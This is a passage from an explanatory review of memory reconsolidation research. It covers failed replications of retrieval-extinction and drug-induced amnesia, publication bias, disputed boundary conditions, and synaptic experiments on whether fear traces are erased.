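Fear came back in both groups, and slightly more in the group that had the reminder. The difference in spontaneous recovery was small (0.17 standard deviations) and not statistically significant (p = 0.35). After the unsignalled shocks, the groups' fear responses were almost identical. A second planned analysis, which scored skin conductance in a more common way, also found no benefit from the reminder.

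This result is informative because the group without a reminder recovered a substantial amount of fear. With 62 people per group, the experiment also had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, the average in a meta-analysis of earlier human experiments. The effect in the 2010 article was larger, at 0.73. The observed figures give a 95% confidence interval from a harm of about half a standard deviation to a benefit of about a fifth. The experiment therefore makes a moderate benefit unlikely but cannot exclude a small one.

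Like the original 2010 experiment, the replication measured recovery from a single trial on each day. Measurements from a single trial are noisy, which can hide a real effect, but the noise would have affected the 2010 experiment just as much, and that experiment had about a third as many people in the same two groups. The replication's participants were also mostly women of about 20, so the result might not apply to everyone.

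Chalkia and colleagues consider whether the reminder works only in an unusual group of people, those who learn easily from occasional shocks. They raise this possibility because several other successful experiments also excluded large numbers of participants. But Chalkia's team used the same schedule of shocks and selected participants in much the same way, so their own sample should have contained such people too.

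### What the original data show

Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalyzed the data from the 2010 article to find out how much the result depended on the choice of participants. Three of their seven sets of analyses followed the original methods, and the other four replaced the experimenters' judgments with more principled rules.

They could reproduce most of the published results of the main experiment with the original selection, but the difference between the groups disappeared with every other selection. McIntosh and Chambers list the alternatives as the criteria printed in 2010, the criteria in the addendum, and no exclusions. They add that even with the original selection, the interaction that tests whether the groups differed in reinstatement was not statistically significant.

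Decisions made after day 1 or day 2 about which participants to keep can affect a result measured on day 3. The recovery score is the difference between day 3 and day 2, so anyone who makes those decisions after looking at the day 2 data is selecting on one of the two measurements in the score. If the decisions differ even slightly between groups, they can unintentionally produce a difference in recovery where none exists.

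The second experiment in the 2010 article, in which people were reminded of only one of two shock-paired squares, excluded 52 of 70 participants through the same kind of selection. Chalkia and colleagues could not test how these exclusions affected the result because they did not have data for everyone excluded. Their reanalysis of the remaining 18 participants did not confirm the reported difference between the two squares.

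Schiller published a reply in 2020, and the journal published a one-page *Corrigendum* (2021) to the reanalysis. The case against the 2010 article also rests on the misreporting, which Schiller and colleagues had already confirmed, and on the registered replication, which used newly collected data.

McIntosh and Chambers concluded that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people. That seems right, and the case for updating also loses the claim that the benefit lasts at least a year and some of the support in the meta-analysis, because both come from the same participants. During peer review, McIntosh and Chambers also learned of similar, unpublished experiments that other laboratories had abandoned because they were losing too many participants.

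The editorial adds that none of this reflects on the quality of other studies, whose results are mixed. In 2020, Chalkia and colleagues counted about as many successful as failed attempts in people, none of which exactly replicated the original study. In a later review that covers spontaneous recovery in particular, Anderson and colleagues report that only a minority of subsequent studies replicated the finding. The brain-imaging studies that seem to show a separate mechanism for retrieval-extinction are also small. Chalkia and colleagues list four, each of which analysed between 19 and 45 heavily selected participants.

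### Measuring pupils as well as sweat

All the successful human experiments had measured fear by skin conductance, and none of the published experiments that measured startle had found the effect. *Reconsolidation in a human fear conditioning study* (2013), for example, reported no effect on several measures, using pictures of things people readily fear. The reminder may change only the part of the fear that skin conductance measures. Alternatively, skin conductance may be a noisy measure, and some of the successes may have been luck.

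In *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance*, Zimmermann and Bach (2020) added pupil size as a third measure. Pupils widen when people expect a shock, and earlier work in Bach's laboratory had suggested that this distinguishes a feared cue from a safe one more accurately than skin conductance does. The researchers trained 71 people at the University of Zurich with three coloured triangles, two of which came with a shock half the time. The design resembled that of the second experiment in the 2010 article. The next day, participants saw one of the shock-paired triangles as a reminder, and ten minutes later they underwent extinction with all three. On the third day, they received four unsignalled shocks, and the researchers tested their fear.

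Zimmermann and Bach tried to give the effect a good chance of appearing by using longer shocks and more training trials than the original study, both of which the meta-analysis had linked to larger benefits. Their main analysis did not exclude anyone for failing to learn.

Responses to both shock-paired triangles rose equally after the unsignalled shocks. The direct comparison showed no difference in pupil size (p = 0.38) or skin conductance (p = 0.27). Including three trials from each session instead of one did not change the result.

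Zimmermann and Bach also repeated the analysis with the exclusion criteria from the addendum. Judged by skin conductance, 49 of the 71 participants had failed to learn or to lose the fear, but only 11 had when judged by pupil size. Both measures came from the same people in the same sessions, so most of those who "failed" by skin conductance had probably learned. If so, the criteria select partly for people whose sweat glands happened to respond at the right moments, and are a poor way to identify people with a memory to rewrite.

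The results from the 22 people who passed by skin conductance show how a false positive could arise. After the shocks, the response to the triangle without a reminder rose significantly (p = 0.025), while the rise for the reminded triangle fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the triangles (p = 0.80), but the two separate tests, taken alone, would suggest that the reminder helped. Schiller and colleagues based their conclusion about the two squares on separate tests of this kind and did not report a direct comparison.

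The evidence against the effect has weaknesses too. The unsignalled shocks also increased responses to the safe triangle, so some of what came back was general wariness rather than fear of the particular cues. Zimmermann and Bach think that reinstatement may be too unreliable in people to be the best test. They aimed for an 85% chance of detecting a reduction of half, but they assumed that the reminder would work about equally well in everyone.

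### Drugs that caused no amnesia

Drug experiments in rodents had seemed more reliable than retrieval-extinction because few failures had been published. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021) began as an attempt to set up a working version of the procedure in Leuven. The team knew of no published failure to cause amnesia for a tone in rodents under standard conditions.

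The researchers preregistered seven experiments. In each, rats learned that a tone came with a shock, heard the tone once the next day as a reminder, and received an injection. A day or two later, the researchers tested how much the rats froze at the tone.

| Drug | Experiments | Rats given the drug, per comparison | Why the drug might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol | 4 | 5 to 8 | Blocks receptors for noradrenaline, and is safe for patients |
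| Rapamycin | 2 | 8 | Interferes with protein synthesis, and some patients already take it |
| Anisomycin | 1 | 10 | Blocks protein synthesis |
| Cycloheximide | Same experiment as anisomycin | 14 | Blocks protein synthesis |

One propranolol experiment exactly copied published work by Dębiec and LeDoux. The anisomycin and cycloheximide experiment copied the behavioural procedure that Nader, Schafe and LeDoux used in 2000, but with the drugs injected under the skin instead of infused into the amygdala.

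None of the drugs caused amnesia. Each comparison was weak evidence, favouring "no effect" over "amnesia" by a factor of only 1.1 to 4.8, but combined they favoured "no effect" by a factor of about ten.

A failure like this could mean that the drugs did not act as intended or that the reminder did not destabilise the memory. Neither explanation would count against the theory.

Luyten and colleagues tested in several ways whether the drug doses were large enough. In a separate experiment with 55 rats, propranolol reduced freezing while it was still in the body. The other three drugs slowed the rats' weight gain for days. These results showed that the doses affected the animals, but not that the drugs could affect memory. The more important check was therefore whether a drug could stop a memory from being stored in the first place.

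Luyten and colleagues gave rats cycloheximide immediately after training. The rats were more afraid the next day, although they should have been less afraid, as in the older experiments on consolidation. In a smaller test with six rats per group, rats given the drug straight after extinction were also more afraid the next day than those given an inactive injection. Luyten and colleagues took this as a sign that the drug had blocked the memory of extinction.

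Luyten and colleagues argue from the extinction result that the drugs could block the storage of a memory. But cycloheximide increased freezing both times, which weakens the argument. If the drug made rats freeze more at a tone a day later, that would explain both results without any effect on storage. They point out that these rats did not freeze more before the first tone, and that cycloheximide did not increase freezing a day after the injection in their earlier experiment, which makes a general effect on freezing less likely. However, a drug that fails to stop a fear from being stored might well fail to stop the same fear from being stored again, so the extinction result does not settle whether cycloheximide could have blocked reconsolidation.

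The second explanation, that the memory stayed stable, is harder to test. There were reasons to expect destabilisation. The memories were recent, the rats froze at the reminder, and the missing shock should have surprised them, since every tone in training had come with one. The procedures were also much like those that had worked elsewhere. Luyten and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure the memory destabilised, and nobody can be sure without an independent sign of it.

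They also note that their rats were of the usual strain, sex and age but came from a different supplier, so small differences in genes or early life might have affected the results. If so, the amnesia occurs under a much narrower range of conditions than the literature suggests.

A series of experiments in mice had a similar outcome. *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* describes an early experiment in which propranolol after a reminder seemed to reduce fear somewhat. The effect disappeared when the researchers tried to strengthen it by changing the injection volume and the type of training. Two later experiments used the original procedure, and their combined data also showed no amnesia. Anisomycin did not reduce the fear either.

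### Midazolam and the original laboratory

Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, report further failures, this time with fear of a chamber rather than a tone. They used midazolam, the sedative Alfei and colleagues had used to study whether amnesia depends on where memory is tested. An experimenter from the original work had joined the Leuven group, so the group could vary the experimenter and the laboratory separately while keeping the rest of the procedure as close to the original as possible.

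| Experimenter | Laboratory | Number of rats | Amnesia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20 and 19, in two experiments | Yes, in both |
| Original | Different | 12 and 15, in two experiments | No |
| Different | Original | 16 | No |
| Different | Different | 12 and 12, in two experiments | No |

The amnesia appeared only when the original experimenter worked in the original laboratory, with rats from the local supplier.

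Schroyens and colleagues do not know why. With so few experiments, the pattern could be partly chance. Rats may also respond to details of handling, smell or noise that researchers don't report in their methods sections, or an experimenter might influence the result without meaning to. The original finding seems repeatable in some sense, because it appeared twice more in the laboratory that first reported it. But other laboratories cannot build on an effect if they cannot find out what produces it.

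The same uncertainty affects the case for retrieval failure. The evidence from Alfei and colleagues that the amnesia is confined to one place depends on midazolam causing amnesia at all, so it can be no more reliable than that effect.

### Results that never appeared in print

Amnesia after a reminder appears hard to obtain, yet the literature contained almost nothing but successes. Schroyens and colleagues suspected that researchers had left their failures unpublished. They tested this using experiments in which rats and mice received a drug around the time of a reminder of a chamber they had learned to fear. They considered only conditions where the theory predicts amnesia, which ruled out memories at least a week old, long reminders and delayed injections. Colleagues who did not know the results decided which experiments to include.

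The final sample had 95 comparisons of a drug with an inactive injection, from 52 articles and 1,896 animals. About 80% of the comparisons were statistically significant, and only one article reported an overall failure.

Even small experiments will usually detect a very large effect, so a high success rate does not prove bias. Schroyens and colleagues therefore looked at how the size of the effect varied with each experiment's precision. Small experiments are less precise, so their results should scatter more widely than those of large ones, but about equally on either side of the true effect. If researchers publish small experiments only when they succeed, those with weak or negative results are left out of the literature, and the least precise published experiments show the largest effects.

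The published results had this lopsided pattern (p < 0.001). Most of the missing experiments would not have had statistically significant results, and many of the published results were close to the threshold for significance. In contrast, the Leuven group's own 27 comparisons with midazolam had an average effect close to zero (0.04 standard deviations).

Publication bias is not the only possible cause of such a pattern. A laboratory that regularly gets large effects may reasonably use fewer animals, which also makes small experiments look more successful. Schroyens and colleagues still found the pattern after allowing for differences between laboratories and drugs, but it was much stronger for midazolam than for the other drugs. When they analysed the drugs separately, they found no clear sign of bias for propranolol or for anisomycin, the drug behind the most famous result in the field,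 after allowing for differences between laboratories. They found no sign at all for MK-801. However, there were few experiments with each drug, so a moderate bias would have been easy to miss.

Schroyens and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by asking the researchers behind the published articles for unpublished data. Seven researchers from five groups sent usable results, amounting to 12 comparisons. About 20% of the unpublished experiments showed significant amnesia, compared with about 80% of the published ones.

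Twelve comparisons is a small sample, and researchers who respond to such a request may differ from those who do not. But Schroyens and colleagues heard about more than twice as much unpublished data as they received. Three groups said they had series of unpublished experiments that met all the criteria but declined to share them, and three other researchers offered data but did not send them in time.

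### How much do the failures rule out?

The failed replications are most damaging to the case for retrieval-extinction in people. The original evidence depended on unreported choices about whom to include, and the same procedure gave no benefit in a much larger sample. The reminder may still help a little, or help under some other procedure. But this experiment gives therapists no good reason to expect that one reminder and a ten-minute break will reliably keep a fear from returning.

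These results also count against two of the rival explanations. If a break strengthens the memory of extinction, or helps people attribute the safe trials to the old cause, it should have reduced the return of fear in Leuven and Zurich, whatever happened to the original memory. The failures suggest that the reminder often makes no difference, and they are not evidence that the reminder procedure merely inhibited the fear memory.

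Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body, while Nader and colleagues had infused anisomycin directly into the amygdala, where the concentration and timing are easier to control. The Leuven experiments therefore do not refute Nader's 2000 result, and Luyten and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to question the phenomenon as a whole. The experiments do challenge the impression that an ordinary injection, the form a treatment for patients would need to take, can easily produce amnesia after a reminder.

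Their estimates of how likely they were to detect the effect also deserve some caution. They based these on published effects, and if publication bias has inflated those, the experiments were less likely to detect the true effect than they estimated. Groups of about eight rats would easily miss a modest effect. The more biased the literature is, the less we can conclude from each small experiment that finds no effect, though a smaller effect would also be less useful.

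Most of the failures described here come from one research group in Leuven, and something about the rats or rooms there might prevent memories from destabilising. That would not explain the results from Zurich or the unpublished failures elsewhere, and it could hardly apply to the reanalysis, which used data that Schiller and colleagues had collected in New York.

Supporters of updating usually reply that the failed experiments lacked some condition that the memory needs to change. Chalkia and colleagues object that this reply makes sense only if at least one procedure works reliably, so that researchers can alter it one step at a time and see when the effect disappears. For people, the 2010 experiment was supposed to be that procedure. Without it, the differences between the successful and failed experiments may not explain their results.

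## Whether unmet conditions explain the failed replications

Supporters of updating can accept the failed replications and keep the theory if the memories in those experiments never became unstable. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* suggests this may be why laboratories get different results from retrieval-extinction. Sceptics object that this explanation would fit any failure, because the usual evidence that a memory became unstable is that the treatment worked.

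### How large is the effect on average?

A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto statistically pooled many experiments that compared retrieval-extinction with ordinary extinction. The reminder gave no significant benefit for fear in animals, even though Monfils and colleagues had developed the procedure in rats. The benefit was small to moderate for fear in people, and large for appetitive memories in animals, which link a cue or a place with a reward. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes an appetitive experiment in which retrieval-extinction weakened rats' preference for places where they had received morphine or cocaine.

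Acunzo (2018), in *Exploring the boundaries of post-retrieval extinction in healthy and anxious individuals*, estimates the effect in humans at 0.40 standard deviations, based on 16 comparisons. (Acunzo is the same person as Kredlow, the first author of the meta-analysis.) With a benefit of that size, the average person who had the reminder would show less returning fear than about two-thirds of the people who did not. The largest plausible effect in Chalkia's replication was about half that size.

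The average may also be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small failed experiments went unpublished, and the human data include the 2010 experiment, which had unreported exclusions. A 2023 reanalysis of the same 16 comparisons put the effect at 0.31, just short of significance (p = 0.06). With 26 studies, the estimate was 0.29 and significant, but there were signs that about six weaker results were missing. *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies* (Walsh, Das and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar but non-significant average benefit (0.32) from behavioural treatments in people with real phobias or traumatic memories.

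An average effect near 0.3 could mean that the reminder helps everyone slightly, or that it helps a lot under the right conditions and not at all otherwise. The defenders' explanation for the failed replications depends on the second possibility. The meta-analysis found that the effect in humans varied with the design of the experiment, whether the cues were neutral or naturally frightening, and the amount of training. But experiments that differ in one of these ways usually differ in others too, so the comparison can suggest that a condition matters, but establishing that it does requires experiments that vary it directly.

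### Surprise at the reminder

The condition with the most support is a prediction error during the reminder. If destabilisation exists to update memories, a reminder that only confirms the memory should not trigger it. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* cites evidence for this condition from crabs, rats and people. It also puts an upper limit on the error, because a large enough error leads the brain to store the experience as a new memory.

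The best-known human evidence comes from Merel Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam, which gives volunteers propranolol after a reminder and measures how strongly they startle. Tom Beckers, later one of the Leuven sceptics, co-authored the key experiments. In 2013 Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt used a picture together with a shock as the reminder. The drug reduced fear in volunteers who had received a shock after only one of the three presentations of the picture in training, and who were therefore less sure a shock would come. It had no effect on those who had received a shock all three times and expected another.

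A second experiment, in 2014, also tested the upper limit. In training, the shock followed every second presentation of the picture, so the next day the first picture without a shock was no surprise, but the second was.

| Reminder | Intended prediction error | Fear a day after propranolol |
|---|---|---|
| One picture without a shock | None | Remained |
| Two pictures without a shock | One | Strongly reduced |
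| Four pictures without a shock | Several | Remained |

The four pictures had not extinguished the fear either, so this group seemed to be in a state between destabilisation and extinction. The result is impressive because two more pictures without a shock made the treatment fail.

Kindt's laboratory later repeated the experiment with 91 people and could not reproduce the result. The day after the drug, the three groups did not differ, and fear returned in all of them after three unsignalled shocks. The control groups, which had either no surprise or several, should still have been afraid, showing how people respond when the memory is intact. But on the first trial, no group startled clearly more at the shock-paired picture than at the safe one, mainly because people now startled at the safe picture too. The researchers therefore could not make the experiment's central comparison. However,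 the response to the shock-paired picture had not fallen in the two-picture group, so the drug probably did not disrupt that memory.

The researchers considered whether the two-picture reminder had failed to surprise people, since their stated expectation of a shock did not fall. They also considered whether it had surprised them too much. These volunteers had been told the exact rule, that a shock would follow every second picture, whereas the original volunteers heard only that it would follow half of them. A broken rule might suggest a new situation and lead the brain to store a separate memory, as latent-cause theory proposes. Or the memory may have been too strong to destabilise. Each explanation is reasonable, but a theory that can explain the same failure by either too little surprise or too much needs a way to measure surprise.

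The evidence that retrieval-extinction depends on surprise is even weaker. In *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* (2018), Cahill, Wood and colleagues trained rats to fear a clicking sound. The next day, one group heard the click alone as a reminder, a second heard it with the usual shock, and a third had no reminder. An hour later, all the rats had extinction training. The researchers then paired the click with a shock once more and measured the next day how much fear had returned.

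Rats whose reminder included a shock regained significantly less fear than rats given no reminder (p = 0.014). If the procedure depends on prediction error, the reminder with a shock should not have helped. Rats reminded by the click alone did not differ significantly from either group.

After three pairings in training, the rats might not have fully expected a fourth. Cahill and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with seven or eight pairings, by which point fear had stopped rising. Both kinds of reminder now reduced the relearning of fear, with no significant difference between them. The groups were small, at about eight rats each.

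Cahill and colleagues also tried to block destabilisation with a drug that acts on dopamine receptors in the amygdala, since dopamine helps to signal prediction errors. The drug should have stopped the reminder from reducing relearning, but the reminder reduced relearning only in the rats that received the drug. This experiment is hard to interpret because the reminder did not help the undrugged rats, so there was no benefit for the drug to block. An attempt to block the GluN2B receptors that destabilisation needs had the same problem.

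The experiments with a shock at the reminder are better evidence that retrieval-extinction can work without prediction error, but they measured only relearning, which strong extinction can also slow. A defender of the prediction-error requirement could also say that the rats noticed a difference, because they received one shock at the reminder and several in each training session. However, if any small difference counts as a prediction error, no experiment could show that prediction error is unnecessary.

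### How long the reminder lasts

A rat that fears a chamber may need some time there to discover that no shock is coming. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* reports experiments on how much time is enough. Three days after being shocked in a chamber, rats returned to it for one, four or five minutes and then received an injection of midazolam or salt water. Other rats received the injections without returning. Midazolam reduced freezing a day later only in rats that had spent four or five minutes in the chamber.

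On the reconsolidation view, the one-minute reminder had only retrieved the memory, while the four-minute reminder had destabilised it. To test this, the researchers gave some rats a one-minute reminder and, half an hour later, 14 minutes of extinction. Others had a four-minute reminder and 11 minutes of extinction, so every rat spent 15 minutes in the chamber without a shock. A week later, fear had recovered after the short reminder but not after the longer one. Fear also recovered when extinction came six hours after the four-minute reminder. In another experiment, only the four-minute reminder slowed the relearning of fear.

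This is the best support for the defenders' explanation, because the researchers used a drug to choose the reminder before they knew how extinction would turn out. If they had tried only the one-minute reminder, they would have reported a failed replication. Two substantial sessions might strengthen extinction more than a very short session and a long one, but this would not easily explain why a six-hour gap removed the benefit. The test also relies on midazolam, whose effect the Leuven group had trouble reproducing.

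The proposed upper limit on reminder length also has evidence against it. Duvarci and colleagues found that anisomycin in the amygdala disrupted the original fear even after extinction. Campbell, Kochli and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition in Fear Memory*, note that rats without the drug showed renewal in a different place, whereas the low fear in the drugged rats did not seem to come from an extinction memory.

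Researchers have found no general rule for how long a reminder should last. Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022) point out in *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation* that rodent experiments with similar training have found amnesia after reminders of very different lengths. They think researchers find the right reminder largely by trial and error.

### Strong memories and old ones

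Stronger memories may be harder to destabilise. This would matter for treatment, because a trauma usually leaves a stronger memory than a few mild shocks do. Campbell and colleagues gave rats ten pairings of a tone with a strong footshock. Midazolam given after a single reminder tone had no effect on this fear. Other rats first had eight days of extinction and then heard the tone in a new chamber, where some of their fear returned. In these rats, midazolam reduced fear of the tone the next day.

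Campbell and colleagues also reversed the order, giving the reminder and the drug before extinction. These rats lost their fear no faster than rats without the drug, so the first result was probably not just the sum of two small effects.

The experiment supports some limit on intense fear, but the strength of the stored memory may not be what matters. If extinction leaves the original memory in place, as most of the evidence suggests, that memory was presumably about as strong after eight days as before, but the rats' level of fear when they heard the reminder had changed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that stress hormones might explain the difference, since a rat in intense fear would have much higher levels of them, but they did not measure any hormones.

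Acunzo tested the same condition for retrieval-extinction in 92 people, 43 of them anxious and 49 healthy. Some had one day of fear training followed by retrieval-extinction or ordinary extinction, and others had three days of training followed by retrieval-extinction. Acunzo expected the reminder to work only on the weaker, one-day memories, but it gave no benefit there, with an effect near zero. Anxious participants also did no better after one day of training than after three. A strong memory cannot explain the failure in the one-day group unless one day of laboratory training already makes a memory too strong.

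The pooled human results also show the opposite pattern, since longer shocks and more training trials went with larger benefits. Both findings could be true if a memory has to be strong enough to measure and weak enough to change, but nobody has said where those limits lie. Schroyens and colleagues note that one laboratory used a shock of 0.8 milliamps to create a strong memory in mice that was hard to destabilise, while another used two shocks of 0.75 milliamps to create a weak memory that was easy to destabilise.

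The evidence on age is just as inconsistent. Suzuki and colleagues found that a fear memory was still vulnerable after 21 days but not after 56, which fits the idea that memories become more resistant with time. Dębiec and colleagues tested memories that were 3, 15 and 45 days old and found no decline in vulnerability. In other experiments the limit fell between three and seven days, or between seven and fourteen. These studies used different procedures, so their limits need not match, but the variation makes it hard to predict whether a given memory is too old to disrupt.

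The conditions also affect one another. According to Schroyens and colleagues, a longer reminder or some new information can sometimes destabilise a memory that would otherwise be too old or too strong. This may well be how memory works, but it also means a researcher whose experiment fails can nearly always name a condition that might have been wrong.

### Could any result count against the theory?

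Schroyens and colleagues base their criticism on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between a theory's core claims and its auxiliary assumptions. The core claims here are that a reminder can destabilise a memory and that a treatment can then change it. The auxiliary assumptions include how strong a memory can be before it resists change. When a prediction fails, scientists can keep the core claims and revise an assumption. Lakatos considered this legitimate if the revision leads to new predictions that turn out to be right.

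Most appeals to unmet conditions do badly by that standard. *Fear not*, a review of research on fear memories, explains that researchers usually identify these conditions from a drug's failure to cause amnesia. Saying that the memory did not destabilise then means little more than that the treatment did not work, so it cannot explain why. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* likewise reports that researchers have mostly discovered conditions after a reminder failed and rarely predicted them.

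The critics admit to having done this themselves. Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, expected an unfamiliar background on the screen to prevent a reminder from destabilising a fear memory. They gave 39 people propranolol after a reminder with either the original background or a new one. The drug should have impaired the memory in the group that saw the original background, as it had in similar experiments in Kindt's laboratory, but it did so in neither group. At the time, they discussed which other conditions might have kept the memory stable.

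Successes get too little scrutiny as well. To attribute a loss of fear to reconsolidation, researchers should at least show that the treatment fails without a reminder, that it fails when given too late, and that the fear does not return. Schroyens and colleagues cite two reviews of human experiments on many kinds of memory. None of the 168 studies in Hardwicke's review had tested all the proposed criteria, and 2 of the 91 in the review by Elsey and colleagues had.

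Passing some of these tests may not be enough either. In *Apparent reconsolidation interference without generalized amnesia*, Alfei, De Gruy and colleagues (2021) re-examined the rats given midazolam after a reminder in a similar chamber. The amnesia depended on prediction error and on the timing of the drug, as the theory requires, but the rats still feared the original chamber.

A vague theory also makes false positives more common. Suppose researchers try 100 combinations of reminder and treatment, 10 of them work, and each experiment has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers would find about 6 real effects. At the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of the other 90 combinations would also appear to work, adding 4 or 5 false positives. Over 40% of the apparent successes would be false, and when these failed to replicate, researchers could easily blame an unmet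 condition.

The conditions may still be real. The experiments on reminder length confirmed a prediction made in advance, so a failure to destabilise the memory could well explain some of the failed replications in rats. This explains the close replications much less well, because those researchers copied procedures that had reportedly already met the conditions. If the memory stayed stable in Leuven or Amsterdam, the cause must be something that the original researchers did not know was important.

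### Looking for a sign of destabilisation

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could tell whether a memory had destabilised before they knew whether the treatment had worked. They could measure a sign of destabilisation in each volunteer after the reminder, then randomly assign people to extinction within the reconsolidation window or six hours later. The theory predicts that the earlier extinction will work better in people who show the sign, with little or no difference in the rest. If fear returned just as often after early extinction as after late extinction in people who clearly showed the sign, unmet conditions could no longer explain the failure.

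Researchers would have to set the cutoff for the sign in advance and validate it on separate data. Otherwise they could choose whatever cutoff matched the people who had improved, and the argument would be circular again.

Fear during the reminder is the easiest candidate to measure, but it does not show whether the memory has become unstable. Rats froze about equally during the one-minute and four-minute reminders, but only the longer one made the memory vulnerable to midazolam. Likewise, a person's startle at a picture shows that the memory is active, but the memory can still remain stable.

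In animals, researchers can look for chemical signs in the brain that a memory has destabilised. The breakdown of proteins at the synapses is one of the best candidates, because it seems to be part of destabilisation. It did not occur in rats after a reminder that lasted only one minute. But researchers have to remove brain tissue to measure it, so they cannot see whether the same animal later loses its fear. They can compare groups, or use a drug to test the reminder in separate animals, as in the midazolam experiments. A therapist cannot use either method to find out whether a particular patient's memory is unstable.

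In people, the Amsterdam laboratory has used changes in how strongly volunteers expect a shock as a sign that a memory has become unstable. In the 2014 experiment, this expectation fell after two pictures without a shock, when the drug worked, but also after four, when it did not, so a fall alone cannot identify an unstable memory. In the replication, 13 of the 31 people in the two-picture group lowered their expectations, but their fear responses the next day were no different from those of the other 18. At best, the ratings show that a volunteer learned something from the reminder.

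The brain-imaging sign that Lee and colleagues mention, a closer link between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, is a more direct candidate because it appears before extinction begins. However, it could also reflect a readiness to learn from extinction, and no one has yet used it to predict which new volunteers will benefit.

*The challenge of memory destabilisation* (2023) called for non-invasive markers that would let a therapist adjust a reminder until the memory became unstable. None of the candidates tested in people can do this yet. Until one can, researchers cannot tell whether a human experiment failed because the memory stayed stable or because the treatment did not change an unstable memory.

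## Whether the physical trace is gone

In rats and mice, researchers can measure the synapses that carry a fear, weaken or strengthen them, and switch on the cells that were active when the animal learned it. These methods test more directly than behaviour does whether a fear that no longer shows is gone from the brain or still stored there. Therapists cannot examine their patients' synapses.

Most of these experiments assume that the brain stores an association by strengthening synapses. When two connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them can become stronger and stay stronger (long-term potentiation, or LTP). Other patterns of activity, usually slower ones, weaken it (long-term depression, or LTD). A stronger synapse tends to have more AMPA receptors and a larger dendritic spine, the small bump on the receiving neuron where the synapse sits. If a fear is stored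 only in strengthened synapses, weakening them erases it. But if the brain also stores the fear in the pattern of connections between neurons, weakening the synapses might only make the memory harder to reach.

### Receptors that leave the synapse

The best-known molecular evidence for erasure comes from mice, which lost calcium-permeable AMPA receptors from the amygdala after retrieval-extinction but not after ordinary extinction. Clem and Huganir (2010), in *Calcium-permeable AMPA receptor dynamics mediate fear memory erasure*, concluded that this loss is central to how extinction can erase a fear.

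Most AMPA receptors keep calcium out of the cell, but some, called calcium-permeable, let it in. The review *AMPA Receptors in Synaptic Plasticity, Memory Function, and Brain Diseases* reports that these appear at synapses in the lateral amygdala within minutes of fear conditioning and stay for several hours. As the memory consolidates, receptors that keep calcium out replace them. Retrieval seems to reverse the exchange, and some researchers think the calcium-permeable receptors mark a synapse that is open to change. On this account, a reminder brings them back, and extinction soon afterwards removes them and leaves the synapse weaker than before.

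The same review cites an experiment in which inactivating AMPA receptors that contain GluR1 removed a fear memory. The fear response evidently depends on these receptors, but it is less clear whether the memory itself does, because a synapse that has lost receptors still exists and could gain new ones.

Counting the receptors also doesn't fully measure how weak a synapse has become. Park, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Group I mGluR-dependent depotentiation in the lateral amygdala*, found that one way of reversing LTP in this region does not require removing them. A synapse could therefore lose its extra strength without any change in the number of these receptors.

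Another difficulty is that Luyten and Beckers could not reproduce, in rats, the behavioural effect that the change in receptors explains. If retrieval-extinction prevents the return of fear only in some laboratories, the receptors may not leave the synapse in every laboratory either.

### Switching a fear off and on again

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi, Fox and colleagues directly tested what happens to a fear when its synapses weaken. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive channel into neurons that carry sound signals to the lateral amygdala, and placed an optical fibre just above that region. Flashes of light could then replace a tone as the conditioned stimulus.

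The rats had learned to press a lever for a reward, and they pressed less when they were afraid. After ten pairings of the light with a footshock, the light alone made them stop pressing. Nabavi and colleagues measured the ratio of AMPA receptor current to NMDA receptor current at synapses in slices of amygdala. The ratio was 4.4 in rats trained with pairings and 2.1 in rats that had received the light and the shocks at separate times, so learning had strengthened the synapses.

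The researchers then gave 12 trained rats 900 flashes at one per second, a pattern that causes LTD. The next day, the light no longer frightened the rats. Five bursts of flashes at 100 per second, which cause LTP, brought the fear back without another shock. The researchers repeated both steps, and the fear disappeared and returned a second time.

After the slow flashes, the rats had weakened synapses and showed no fear. Clem and Huganir took much the same evidence as a sign of erasure, but these rats could regain the fear without relearning it.

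LTP might have made the input strong enough to frighten any rat, whatever it had learned. Nabavi and colleagues tested this in nine rats that had not yet had any pairings, and LTP did not make them afraid of the light. After the same rats had learned the fear and lost it through LTD, LTP restored it. Something from the training must therefore have survived the weakening. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that LTP may need to act on the particular synapses that the training selected, or that the training may also have made other changes that LTD does not undo.

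The slow flashes did not weaken the synapses very much either. In recordings from anaesthetised rats, they reduced the response in the amygdala to 82% of its starting level, and the fast flashes raised it to 118%. Apparently, a fairly modest change in synaptic strength can determine whether an animal shows a learned fear.

Nabavi and colleagues also tried LTP after ordinary extinction, but it did not restore the fear in either the five rats that had learned to fear a tone or the five that had learned to fear the light. If extinction had worked by weakening the synapses that training had strengthened, LTP should have restored the fear, as it did after LTD. The groups are small, but the result counts against Bellfy and Kwapis's suggestion that extinction partly reverses the original strengthening. It fits the view that extinction leaves those synapses unchanged and suppresses the fear through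 another mechanism.

As a test, LTP can therefore reveal a memory whose synapses have weakened, but it can miss an intact memory that is suppressed.

### Lost memories that respond to light

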